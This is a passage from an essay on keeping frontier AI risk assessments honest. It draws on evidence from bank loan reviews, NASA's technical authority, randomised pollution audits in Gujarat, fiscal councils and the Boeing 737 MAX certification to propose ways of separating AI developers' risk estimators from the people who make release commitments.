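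The share sale may have mattered even more. Under US law, investors can sue a company over misleading statements in a registration document, so its lawyers have good reason to disclose anything that might matter. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) shows how extensively Anthropic disclosed risks. Zinner found no separate announcement of the declaration in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, which suggests the filing determined when and where the company disclosed it.

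Investors might also have welcomed the news that the threshold had been met, because it could look like progress on Anthropic's core business plan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the original filing that the plan was to have AI improve AI, and that the company expected to lose to rivals if this failed. He also thought that Anthropic was understating both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

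These explanations are compatible with Karnofsky's. The lack of a penalty made it easier for Anthropic to declare the threshold met, and METR's findings and the share sale gave it reasons to do so that week. But developers sometimes report honestly even when a threshold carries a penalty. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" while its policy still provided for a halt if safeguards were inadequate. A better test of Karnofsky's view would be a finding that wouldn't appeal to investors, such as a high risk of misalignment in a model that Anthropic was already selling.

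### Keeping the promise and moving the assessors

Critics can reply to Karnofsky that if a promise puts pressure on a company's risk assessors, the company should keep the promise and have someone else assess the risk. The August report supports this reply, because METR worked from the same private figures as Anthropic but preferred "roughly two" to Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2".

Karnofsky wanted outside reviews too, but he thought suitable reviewers would be hard to find. Many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company. If a reviewer reached an unreasonable conclusion, Anthropic would struggle to rebut it without revealing confidential details. The new policy therefore required outside review only in limited circumstances involving very capable models, although Karnofsky thought the requirement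 should ideally start somewhat earlier. Williams and Freund answered that if there were too few qualified reviewers, Anthropic could help increase their number by committing to work with them.

Moving the assessors also wouldn't have made the evidence clearer. METR called it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold in July, while most of the researchers involved leaned toward thinking it had not. Someone would still have had to decide whether "plausible" was enough to trigger a pause. The company would face the same pressure again if it made that decision, and it could change any policy that specified the answer.

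The critics' reply also doesn't address Anthropic's argument about competition. If pausing alone would only help less careful rivals, an independent assessor would make a bad promise harder to escape. But the reply weakens the argument that honesty required Anthropic to drop the promise, because the company could have tried independent assessment first. METR published its finding of "plausible" more than eight months after Anthropic dropped the promise, so nobody has seen how a company still committed to pausing would have responded to it.

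## Separating estimators from committers inside an organisation

A company can protect its risk estimates without abandoning its promises if the people who estimate a risk neither make the commitments that depend on the estimate nor answer for them. The estimators can be outside auditors or a separate group inside the company. Much of the evidence on internal separation comes from banks, where someone who approved a loan later has to judge whether the borrower will repay it, much as an executive who announced a model later has to judge whether it is safe to release. Bad loans are common and come to light within a few years, so researchers can check the judgments against what happened.

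### Replacing the person who made the promise

In Staw's 1976 experiment, students who had inherited a failing investment put less new money into it than students who had chosen it. *Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) looked for a similar pattern in 132 California banks over nine years. A bank that expects to lose money on a loan sets money aside as a provision, and it writes the loan off once it gives up on it. Both lower the bank's profit and come close to admitting that the loan was a mistake. Turnover among senior executives predicted provisions and write-offs. The reverse didn't hold, so it's less likely that banks were simply dismissing executives over bad loans.

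The departures and the write-offs could still have had a common cause. A board that has decided to write off losses may start by replacing the executives. New executives also have a selfish reason to report losses early, a practice researchers call a "big bath", because people will blame their predecessors and later results will look better.

India's state-owned banks allow a cleaner test. Their chief executives must retire at 60, so the timing of their departure has nothing to do with the loans. Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri (2019), in *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks*, examined 79 such departures. Provisions rose by 8.5 percent relative to income in a new chief executive's first quarter. The increase mostly anticipated loans that later went bad, which counts against the big-bath explanation. Lending also fell by 7 percent during the transition year, but not because new chief executives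 had cut off borrowers their predecessors were propping up. Share prices dropped by 1.7 percent around the new chief executives' first results. Sarkar and colleagues concluded that new chief executives knew too little about their banks' risks and were protecting themselves.

During the 2008 financial crisis, newcomers' caution was more useful. India's central bank let banks ease the terms of troubled loans without recording them as bad. A chief executive already in office before the crisis could use this to keep profits up until retirement, while a newcomer would probably still be there when the loans failed. Eleven of the 27 state-owned banks changed chief executives during the crisis. Tantri (2024), in *The Role of Bank CEOs In Zombie Lending During A Crisis*, found that these banks were 29 percent less likely to lend to companies that already couldn't cover their interest payments before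 the crisis. When the central bank later audited the loans, it found larger shortfalls in provisions at banks that had kept their old chief executives.

Tantri also found that new chief executives of banks short of capital delayed admitting losses, as their predecessors had, because doing so could have threatened the bank's survival. A new executive at an AI developer has no earlier announcement to defend, but if an honest finding would endanger the company, they have nearly as much reason to avoid it as the person who made the announcement.

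A newcomer can also take over a predecessor's beliefs. Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006), in *Stuck in the Past*, gave managers information about a new product and later told them how it was doing. They varied how promising the early information looked and how involved the managers were in the decision to launch. Managers who had no part in that decision still stuck with a failing product, mainly because they gave too much weight to their early optimism when they read the bad news. A successor who has spent a month studying the launch plan may therefore have lost much of the advantage of being new.

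Even a slight sense of connection to the first decision-maker may lead a successor to keep funding a failing project. In the last experiment in *Vicarious entrapment*, economics students wrote about working with others or about working alone, then took over a stranger's failing investment. Those who had written about working with others put more money into it. With only 33 students, this is weak evidence, but the recommendation to bring in true outsiders is sensible. In a working organisation, Dunegan and colleagues found only conditional support for splitting the first decision from later ones. A company that splits them should probably show the new decision-maker the test results before the launch plan.

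### A handover that people expect

A company can give a judgement to someone new without waiting for anyone to leave. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) studied a multinational bank in Argentina whose policy recommended moving each business borrower to a new loan officer after three years. Officers rated their borrowers every month from 1 (the safest) to 5. At the end of an officer's second year with a borrower, companies rated 2 were no more likely to default than companies rated 1, after allowing for other banks' ratings of the same companies. At the end of the third year, with a handover close, companies rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default.

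Ratings that a computer calculated from financial data showed no such pattern, so the borrowers probably hadn't changed. The officers' ratings also became more accurate for borrowers who ended up staying with the same officer, so the prospect of a handover was apparently enough to improve accuracy.

The officers had good reason to fear a successor. An officer who downgraded a borrower in the third year lost about 15 percent of the companies they managed. If the successor revealed the problem instead, the damage to the first officer's career was two to four times as large. Successors who reported bad news in their first six months suffered no harm.

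These figures allow a rough estimate of how likely exposure must be before a self-interested officer would report a problem. Let the officer's loss be 1 from reporting the problem and r if someone else exposes it, and let q be the chance of exposure. The average loss from hiding the problem is q × r, so the officer reports it only if q is greater than 1/r. With r between 2 and 4, the chance of exposure has to be above 25 to 50 percent. A handover to a competent successor could well achieve that, but a spot check of one case in ten would not unless r were above 10. This estimate ignores conscience and the hope that the borrower will recover before anyone looks.

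An AI developer could copy this without permanently moving anyone by having a second team reassess every model some months later, and telling the first team about this before that team starts its own assessment. The second team would need the same freedom the Argentine successors had to report bad news without being penalised.

### A rating that brings in a second team

A bank can also wait until a loan's rating falls to a certain level before it monitors the lender responsible for it more closely or transfers the loan to someone else. *Banking on commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) found that both measures reduced escalation in commercial lending. But some lenders resisted downgrading borrowers when a downgrade would bring intervention, and committed even more to them.

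A poor rating moves a loan to the second team, but the original lender assigns that rating. Suppose 100 loans deserve a transfer and lenders keep 30 of them by rating them slightly too well. The second team handles the other 70 better than the original lenders would have, so the rule appears to work in the bank's records. The comparison leaves out the 30 loans that lenders kept. These probably include the loans whose lenders are most reluctant to admit a mistake, which are the ones for which the bank most needed the rule.

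Any threshold that brings in a second team can have the same effect. If a score of 50 on a hacking test sends a model to an independent panel, a product team that considers the panel slow or hostile has a reason to settle for 48. It might do so even if the panel would have approved the release, because reaching 50 would mean going through the review as well as any delay or safeguards that the safety framework requires.

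Such thresholds can still be useful. *Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) examined about 76,000 mortgage applications at a European bank. Loan officers, whose pay depended on the volume of lending, could approve safer applications themselves. Riskier ones needed approval from a risk manager, who had a fixed salary and whose department was blamed for excessive defaults. In May 2009 the bank began requiring a risk manager's approval for more applications. The odds of default in the newly covered group then fell by about 60 percent compared with the trend for other loans.

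The effect is also visible in default rates on either side of the threshold. Among loans for 90 to 100 percent of a home's value, borrowers rated 5, whom loan officers could approve alone, defaulted 4.36 percent of the time. Borrowers rated 6 had a worse risk rating, but a risk manager had reviewed them, and only 2.54 percent defaulted.

Some officers changed the details of an application to avoid a review. The bank's system kept the earlier entries, so Berg could identify applications that would have needed approval as first entered. Accounting for these changes lowered the estimated reduction in defaults only slightly, from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

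Reviews achieved less at six Swiss banks, where they did not make ratings of small businesses more informative overall. *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) analysed 10,568 of these ratings, most of which needed a second person's approval. Loan officers proposed higher ratings when they knew someone else would have to approve them. Reviewers expected this and reversed part of the inflation. Experienced officers inflated the parts that reviewers were least likely to correct.

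Brown and colleagues point out that small-business lending leaves loan officers more discretion than mortgage lending does. An officer assessing a small company judges the quality of its management and its outlook, which are harder to check than the income and house prices used in mortgage lending. An AI risk assessment contains both kinds of evidence. A second team can rerun an automated test, but will find it harder to correct the first team's opinion of how much a model would help a novice.

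A developer could make the trigger harder to avoid by keeping the first complete set of results, including runs that the team later replaced. The second team could also review some models that scored below the threshold, often enough that a team hiding a problem would expect to be caught. The safest option is for the second team to assign the score itself, although it would then have to do much of the work on every model.

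### Stopping rules written in advance

A company can separate the commitment from the later judgment by setting its stopping conditions before anyone has results to defend. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) tested this on senior executives in product launch experiments. The executives were strongly inclined to continue with failing products. Asking them to set their own stopping rules at launch didn't help much, and neither did giving them better information. The bias shrank most when the executives committed at launch to a predetermined rule, or when someone new decided whether to continue. Bringing in a new person worked slightly better, but neither method eliminated the bias.

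Executives may set themselves lenient rules, or feel free to reinterpret a rule because they wrote it. A manager who promised to withdraw a product if its market share fell below 10 percent might see it fall to 8 percent and decide that the rule was never meant for a year with a price war. OpenAI was in a similar position when it explained what it had meant by its rule on misalignment safeguards, whether or not its explanation was right. Developers set most of the thresholds in safety frameworks for themselves, and the experiments suggest that they would be more likely to keep to limits written by someone else.

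The evidence on rules is not entirely consistent, however. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw compared several remedies for escalation in a 1992 experiment and found that minimum targets did reduce people's commitment to a failing choice, if missing them would lead to a change of policy. A rule can also be wrong, because people write it when they know least. It may end a good project over one bad result that nobody foresaw.

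Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017), in *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, tried a less rigid method, presenting the original decision as a "real option", meaning a first investment that buys the right to continue or stop after learning more. People who had seen the project this way took later bad news more seriously. In this setting, keeping the original decision maker led to less escalation than bringing in a new one, the opposite of the usual result, possibly because the people who made the first decision best understood why the later event mattered.

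A developer could announce a model the same way, stating that it will train the model now and decide in June, after a specified test, whether to release it. This would make the release date conditional on that one test. Nobody appears to have tried this on risk assessors, and it works only if the company hasn't already promised customers the model for July.

### NASA's technical authority

Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, the managers responsible for the shuttle's cost and schedule could also waive its technical requirements. The safety staff who were supposed to check these managers depended on the shuttle programme for funding. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority could grant waivers. It would also verify that a shuttle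 was ready to launch and decide what counted as an anomaly, so shuttle managers could no longer classify a foam strike as less serious on their own.

NASA made its chief engineer the technical authority, and the chief engineer delegated the role to senior engineers known as technical warrant holders. In 2005 the Return to Flight Task Group, which reviewed NASA's preparations for the next launch, accepted the plan, but seven of its members added a much more critical statement. They had often heard staff say they would have approached the work very differently had they known the shuttle would be out of service for two years. NASA had kept setting near-term launch dates, which made slower and more thorough repairs look impractical. A technical authority with the power to refuse waivers can't easily make up for repairs that engineers never proposed because of the launch date.

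Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT modelled the new authority in 2005 and warned that it could lose influence as memories of the accident faded. If several flights go well, managers start to think they have solved the safety problem, and ambitious engineers look for other jobs. The people left in the authority then have less influence when they disagree with the programme.

NASA's head, Michael Griffin, reorganised the system in 2006 so that technical authority ran through the agency's engineering and safety organisations, separately from the managers of each programme. People who disagreed with a decision could appeal as far as Griffin himself. That June the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam from part of its fuel tank might damage it. Griffin overruled them. He reasoned that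 the crew could take refuge on the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and that waiting would crowd the remaining flights together before the shuttle's planned retirement in 2010. Scolese and O'Connor didn't appeal, because they agreed that the crew could take refuge on the station. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

The safe return doesn't show who was right, because a flight with a 2 percent chance of disaster returns safely 49 times out of 50. But NASA handled this disagreement much better than the foam strike of 2002. Two senior people outside the programme put their objections on record, and everyone knew who had accepted the risk and why. The schedule was still one of the reasons for accepting it. The reform had made the estimate more independent, but the person who made the final decision was also responsible for finishing the station on time.

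### Judging how people reached an estimate

A company can also reduce the pressure on estimators by changing what it praises and blames them for. In Simonson and Staw's experiment, people were less committed to a failing choice when they expected to be judged on how they made their decisions rather than on the results. A manager judged on their reasoning can stop a failing project and still get credit. Making bad results less threatening also reduced people's commitment to the failing choice.

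Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded in a 1999 review of the research that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thinking only under rather special conditions. People have to know before they form an opinion that they will need to explain it. Their audience should be well informed, care about accuracy and have a legitimate reason to ask, and they shouldn't know which answer it prefers. People tend to move towards the preferred answer if they know it, and to look for ways to defend what they did if they have already committed themselves.

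Few testers at AI developers are likely to meet these conditions. If they report to the executive who announced the release date, they know which answer that executive would prefer. They could instead report to someone who has made no promise about the model and who tells them before testing begins that they will have to explain their methods afterwards. Asking the executive to justify the date after a bad result would probably be too late.

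People judged only by their process can follow every step and still be wrong. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament. Those held accountable for accuracy made better forecasts than those held accountable for process, and the gap grew over time. Process accountability made people better at sharing what they knew, and combining the two also worked well. These forecasters had no failing project to defend, which may explain much of the difference from Simonson and Staw's result.

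An AI developer could assess its testers on both accuracy and reasoning. It could score their accuracy on forecasts it can soon check, such as how long testing will take or how well the next model will do on a known test. It may never learn the right answer for the chance of a catastrophe, so it would have to judge the reasoning behind those estimates.

### The price of separation

Taking an estimate away from the people who did the work often means giving it to people who know less. *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use* (Qian, Strahan and Yang, 2015) found that in Chinese banks, ratings predicted outcomes better when the loan officer and the branch president who approved the loan had worked together longer. *Labor Turnover, Information Production, and Bank Risk* (Norden, Van Doornik and Wang, 2025) found that high staff turnover makes banks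 worse at producing information and increases their risk.

More layers of approval can also lose information. Skrastins and Vig studied a reorganisation of roughly 2,000 Indian bank branches and found that loans performed worse in branches that became more hierarchical. However, hierarchical branches did better where corruption was common. Separation is therefore probably most useful where people are strongly tempted to give the wrong answer and an outsider can understand the evidence. A safety test that could cost the company months of sales creates such a temptation, but an outsider may not understand a strange result that only the model's trainers can explain.

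A second assessment also takes time. The European bank's risk managers usually decided within a day or two, but an unfamiliar team might need weeks to learn how a new AI model behaves. In the earlier example of testing before a fixed release date, spending three of the eight weeks on the handover would raise the chance of missing a fault from 9 to 22 percent. The handover would be worthwhile only if the second team's independence made up for the lost testing. The company could avoid losing testing time by starting both teams at once, but it would need roughly twice the staff.

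Independence can also leave estimators with little influence. A team that doesn't attend planning meetings may hear about a release only after the sales department has signed contracts. If it attends all of them, it may come to share the planners' hopes. NASA addressed this by having people work alongside a programme without being paid by it, though Griffin could still overrule them.

A separate team may also warn too often, because its members take the blame for a disaster but not for a needless delay. If 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and the team objects to 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 50 percent of the harmless ones, only 9 of its 54 objections will concern a dangerous model. Executives who have seen five out of six warnings prove unfounded will start to discount them, and the team may respond by making its warnings more alarming.

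The bank Berg studied limited excessive caution through an implicit understanding that risk managers would approve a certain share of applications. They approved about 80 percent. That can work across thousands of mortgages, but an AI developer releases only a few major models a year, too few for its assessors to reasonably commit to an approval rate in advance. The developer could instead keep a record of the assessors' past warnings and what later testing found, including for models it delayed. Executives could then judge how much weight to give the next warning, and the assessors would have a reason not to object to everything.

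## What makes outside assessors independent

A second team inside a company has the same employer as the people who made the promise. An outside firm avoids that problem, but if the company picks the firm and pays its fees, the firm also has a reason to give the answer the company wants. Researchers tested a remedy among pollution auditors in India. Government budget forecasts and the certification of a new aircraft provide related evidence.

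### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain highly polluting plants to send its pollution regulator an audit every year. Under the original system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons to measure pollutants in the plant's smoke and wastewater. As safeguards, the court that created the system had barred auditing firms from working for the same plant more than three years in a row and had made filing false reports grounds for losing their licence.

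In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), plants in this system reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers and the regulator randomly moved about half of 473 plants to a new system for 2009 and 2010. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges visited unannounced to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter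 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some plants in the old system, whose auditors weren't expecting it. The legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in boiler smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors in the old system reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded it, but the colleges found that 59 percent did.

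| | Old system, auditors | Old system, colleges | New system, auditors | New system, colleges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants within the limit | about 85% | 56% | about 67% | about 62% |

Auditors in the old system tended to report figures just under the limit, probably because a narrow pass attracts little attention and inventing a figure costs less than measuring one. The practice continued under the new system, but the gap between reported and measured compliance shrank from about 29 percentage points to 5.

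Auditors in both the old and new systems arranged their visits in advance, but readings under the new system were much closer to the colleges'. This suggests that the larger gap under the old system did not arise mainly because plants cleaned up for the auditors and went back to normal before the colleges came.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, reports a 28 percent reduction. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and part of it was due to a few extreme readings in the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They thought the extreme readings were genuine because those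 plants had a history of violations.

The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, which fits the way the regulator imposed penalties. Plants that were slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in less than 10 percent of cases when a reading was under one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 percent when it was over ten times the limit.

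Karnofsky's remedy for the pressure on Anthropic's risk assessors was to remove the severe consequences of bad news. Gujarat instead kept its penalties for pollution and changed how auditors were hired, paid and checked. The penalties then gave the worst polluters a reason to clean up.

### Which part of the reform worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central pay and repeat measurements together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. They had too few plants to test each change separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. An auditor who is paid more but expects no checks can still invent the readings. If plants can choose their auditor, a reputation for leniency remains valuable to an auditor even when someone occasionally repeats a measurement.

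The evidence is weaker for two parts of the new system, the accuracy bonus and the repeat measurements. Reported pollution in the new system had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system when the bonus began. The bonus probably made auditors more honest, but every auditor in the new system became eligible for it at the same time, so something else that changed that season could also explain the jump. Repeat measurements may also have had their own effect. In the old system, auditing firms reported more accurately after the colleges had rechecked one of their clients.

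The experiment rules out the possibility that the new system just attracted more honest firms. In the second year, 15 firms worked in both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new rules.

Research on credit ratings offers some evidence on how payment affects assessors. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies. One charged the companies it rated, and the other charged investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake. The agencies may also have differed in other ways, but it's hard to see why those differences would grow with the fees.

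Gujarat extended a version of the reform to the whole state in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the regulator nor the auditor can influence the choice. Plants pay for their audits again, but at a fixed price. This seems a reasonable compromise because a plant that can't choose its auditor or negotiate the fee has less leverage over the auditor, although it could still offer a bribe. The 28 percent reduction was measured in the experiment, not in this statewide version.

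India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also require random assignment of auditors and leave fees to later guidelines. The rules bar anyone who has ever had a financial interest in a company from auditing it. But an auditor's listed duties include audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company itself, so it's unclear how far random assignment will extend.

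Duflo and colleagues estimated that the experimental system cost about $1,300 more per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, mainly from lower pollution. They called these figures far from definitive. They also warned that the people who repeat the measurements might begin to collude with the auditors over a period longer than two years.

### Budget forecasts under a deficit limit

Governments also forecast results that voters will judge them on. Optimistic forecasts of tax revenue let a government avoid cutting spending or raising taxes. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, compared official forecasts from 33 countries with what happened.

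| Forecast made | Budget balance too optimistic by | Growth too optimistic by |
|---|---|---|
| One year ahead | 0.2% of GDP | 0.4 percentage points |
| Two years ahead | 0.8% of GDP | 1.1 percentage points |
| Three years ahead | 1.5% of GDP | 1.8 percentage points |

A government that expected a deficit of 1 percent of GDP in three years would therefore have had, on average, a deficit of 2.5 percent. Frankel thought greater uncertainty about the distant future left more room for wishful thinking. The bias was also larger in booms, when governments seem to have assumed that the boom would last.

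Countries that use the euro have agreed under the Stability and Growth Pact to keep their deficits below 3 percent of GDP. Their two-year budget forecasts were about 0.9 percent of GDP more optimistic than other countries'. In the full sample, the differences in one-year and three-year forecasts could have been chance, although the three-year difference was clear within Western Europe. Frankel concluded that governments were meeting the limit by changing their forecasts instead of their policies.

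Frankel and Schreger (2013) found in *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone* that the bias was particularly strong in countries already over the limit. Across 17 European countries, including some outside the euro, each extra percentage point of deficit went with a forecast of about 0.47 points more improvement over the next year, but the actual extra improvement was about 0.17 points. According to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, most euro countries over the limit forecast every year until the 2010 crisis that they would get back under it.

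This resembles an AI developer that has promised to add safeguards by a certain date and reports each quarter that it will soon catch up. But the limit can't be the only cause of the bias, because the United States and Britain, which don't use the euro, also overestimated their three-year budget balances, by about 3 percent of GDP. The data also include the 2008 financial crisis, which made many earlier forecasts look too optimistic, whatever the forecasters' motives.

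A target can also make forecasters too cautious. Canada overestimated its deficits between 1994 and 2004, possibly to reduce the risk of missing its balanced-budget target. Frankel found no excess optimism in countries' budget forecasts from the five years before they joined the euro, although their growth forecasts were too optimistic. Admission depended on the deficits they reported, so an optimistic budget forecast wouldn't have helped them.

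### Do fiscal councils help?

Many countries have set up fiscal councils, public bodies independent of the finance ministry that make or check official forecasts. In Chile, panels of outside experts have had a similar role since 2000. They estimate the long-run trends that determine how much of a deficit the government can attribute to a temporary downturn. Frankel credits these panels with keeping Chile's forecasts free of optimism, even in booms. Chile may also have been lucky, because the price of copper, its main export, rose strongly from 2003 to 2008. Some of Frankel's data for Chile go back to 1977, so part of its good record predates the panels.

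Studies of larger groups of countries found similar results. Frankel and Schreger found that forecasts for euro countries over the 3 percent limit were less optimistic if an independent institution produced them. *Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2018) found tentative evidence that forecasts were more accurate in countries with a council. Neither result proves that the councils were responsible, because a government that wants honest forecasts is also more likely to create a council.

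*Does oversight pay off?* (Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia, 2026) reduced this problem by using the different dates at which countries introduced their councils. It covered 55 European and Latin American countries from 1998 to 2019. Growth forecasts became more accurate within two years after a country introduced a council, but revenue and spending forecasts took four to five years to improve. Metz and colleagues suggest that governments respond gradually to repeated public scrutiny. However, a government might introduce a council together with other reforms, such as better training for its forecasters, which could also take years to have an effect.

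A government's forecasts can influence outside assessors even if the government doesn't control them. Merola and Pérez (2013), in *Fiscal forecast errors*, compared governments' deficit forecasts for 15 European countries with those of the European Commission and the OECD. No single government controls either body, yet their forecasts had some of the same problems as the governments' own. Merola and Pérez suggest that staff at the two bodies lacked information and used the governments' forecasts to try to infer what the governments privately knew. In doing so, they may have absorbed the governments' political bias.

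Fiscal councils are in a better position if they can refuse to approve what they haven't been able to check. In 2022 the governments of Portugal, Slovakia and Britain tried to rush budgets through without their councils' scrutiny, but backed down when the councils refused, according to Funcas (2024), a Spanish research foundation. In Britain, turmoil in the bond market probably did more to change the government's mind. Spain's council later gave only a qualified endorsement to the forecasts behind the 2025 budget because the government hadn't told it enough about the budget's measures.

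### Boeing staff working for the regulator

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify a new aircraft before airlines can fly it. The FAA has too few specialists to do all the work itself, so it lets some employees of the manufacturer act on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees checked much of the design of the 737 MAX. Boeing chose and paid them, and they reported to Boeing managers.

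The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another in March 2019, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused new flight software, called MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly.

Before the 737 MAX was certified, Boeing was losing orders to a new Airbus model and promised airlines that pilots who already flew the older 737 would need no simulator training for the MAX. It agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if they did need it. Anyone who concluded that MCAS was complicated enough to require this training would therefore have cost Boeing hundreds of millions of dollars and taken away a selling point.

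Congressional staff investigated the Boeing 737 MAX for 18 months. Their final report, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), describes pressure to cut costs, keep to the schedule and avoid slowing production. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about this test, but nobody told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of these employees perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

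The FAA was formally independent, but it was also at fault. In its announcement, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" as well as Boeing's errors and secrecy. On some safety questions, FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists. Business Jet Traveler quotes the report as finding that the FAA "missed its own opportunities" to change the aircraft's direction. Moving the certification work to the FAA might therefore have achieved little if its managers had overruled the findings.

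The investigation has limits, since the committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report with hindsight. A separate committee, appointed by the US transportation secretary, had concluded in January 2020 that the system of delegation was basically sound. The FAA had delegated work to company staff for decades, during which flying became very safe. An outside engineer who relied on the same four-second assumption could also have approved MCAS.

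In December 2020 Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve the employees manufacturers choose for this work, and banned managers from interfering with them. This is a smaller change than Gujarat's, because the company still proposes the assessors and pays them. But it keeps the work with people who know the aircraft, whom the FAA would struggle to replace.

### Choosing assessors for AI models

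Random assignment requires several assessors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 auditing firms in the first year of the experiment, and more of them volunteered than the researchers needed. Far fewer organisations can assess a frontier AI model. If only four can, and two have ties to the developer, the draw is between the other two, and the developer can court both in advance.

India's ban on auditors who have ever had a financial interest in the company would make this shortage worse. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a set of proposals for auditing AI companies, notes that many experts hold shares in them. It recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and limits on selling other services to a developer under audit. Because there are so few experts, it would allow exceptions if auditors justify and disclose them. Disclosure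 lets readers discount a conflicted auditor's findings but doesn't make those findings more accurate.

A new assessor also needs time to learn how a developer trains and tests its models. Duflo and colleagues suggested longer assignments for this kind of work. An outside body could appoint an assessor for three years. The developer would pay fixed fees into a common fund and could not end the contract early. The assessor would then get to know the models without having to please the developer to keep the job. It might still become friendly with the developer's staff, which is a reason to have someone else repeat some of its tests.

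### Access to models and the right to publish

AI assessors depend on developers for access even more than the European Commission depends on governments. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites a 2024 paper in which Casper and colleagues argued that "black-box" access, where auditors can only send a model inputs and read its outputs, is not enough for a rigorous audit.

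An assessor with limited access may have good reason to rely on the developer's own estimate. Suppose the developer estimates a 2 percent chance that a model would cause serious harm, while the assessor's few tests suggest 10 percent. Because the developer has seen far more evidence, the assessor gives the two figures equal weight and reports 6 percent. If the developer's figure was too low because of a promised release date, the independent estimate includes half of that error. The assessor could avoid this by writing down its own figure before it sees the developer's, and publishing both.

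It could also follow Spain's fiscal council and give a qualified opinion, listing what it wasn't able to check. This works only if the developer can't remove the list, but Anthropic was able to redact METR's November review. Developers have some legitimate secrets. For example, a detailed account of a model's hacking skills could help attackers. But if a developer can decide which findings to withhold, readers can't tell whether it is withholding them for security reasons or to protect its reputation.

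Assessors can be independent without publishing everything. In Gujarat, auditors sent their reports to the regulator, which could act on them. India's 2025 rules treat unauthorised disclosure as misconduct. An AI assessor could give the full report to a public authority and publish a shorter version, with the authority deciding what to leave out. The 737 MAX case suggests that the authority would also need specialists who understand the report and managers who listen to them.

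### Assessment before and after release

Repeat measurements are probably the easiest part of the Gujarat reform to copy for AI. A second assessor could rerun a random fifth of a developer's automated tests. If the developer had run 40 tests and made three of them too easy, a random sample of eight would include at least one of the three about half the time. That could be enough to deter a developer if being caught would harm it at least twice as much as reporting the worse result. Where the assessment rests on an expert's opinion, a second expert could give an opinion without seeing the first.

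The timing of the repeat tests is harder to copy for AI models. If a repeat test two weeks later shows that a plant underreported its pollution, the regulator can still make it clean up. If an AI model is retested after its release, customers are already using it, and a developer that has published the model itself for anyone to download can't take it back. Checks after release can discourage a developer from softening the next assessment, but they come too late to stop the release of a dangerous model.

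An assessor that has to finish before release is as short of time as the developer's own testers and starts out knowing less. With only two weeks, it will probably have to rely more on the developer's tests, and may adopt more of the developer's optimism. A fixed minimum period, counted from the day the assessor gets access to the final version of the model, would help, as would the right to refuse an opinion if the developer releases the model sooner. The fiscal councils that resisted rushed budgets could point to a legally required process. Without such a process, the developer can still release the model when an AI assessor refuses to give an opinion.

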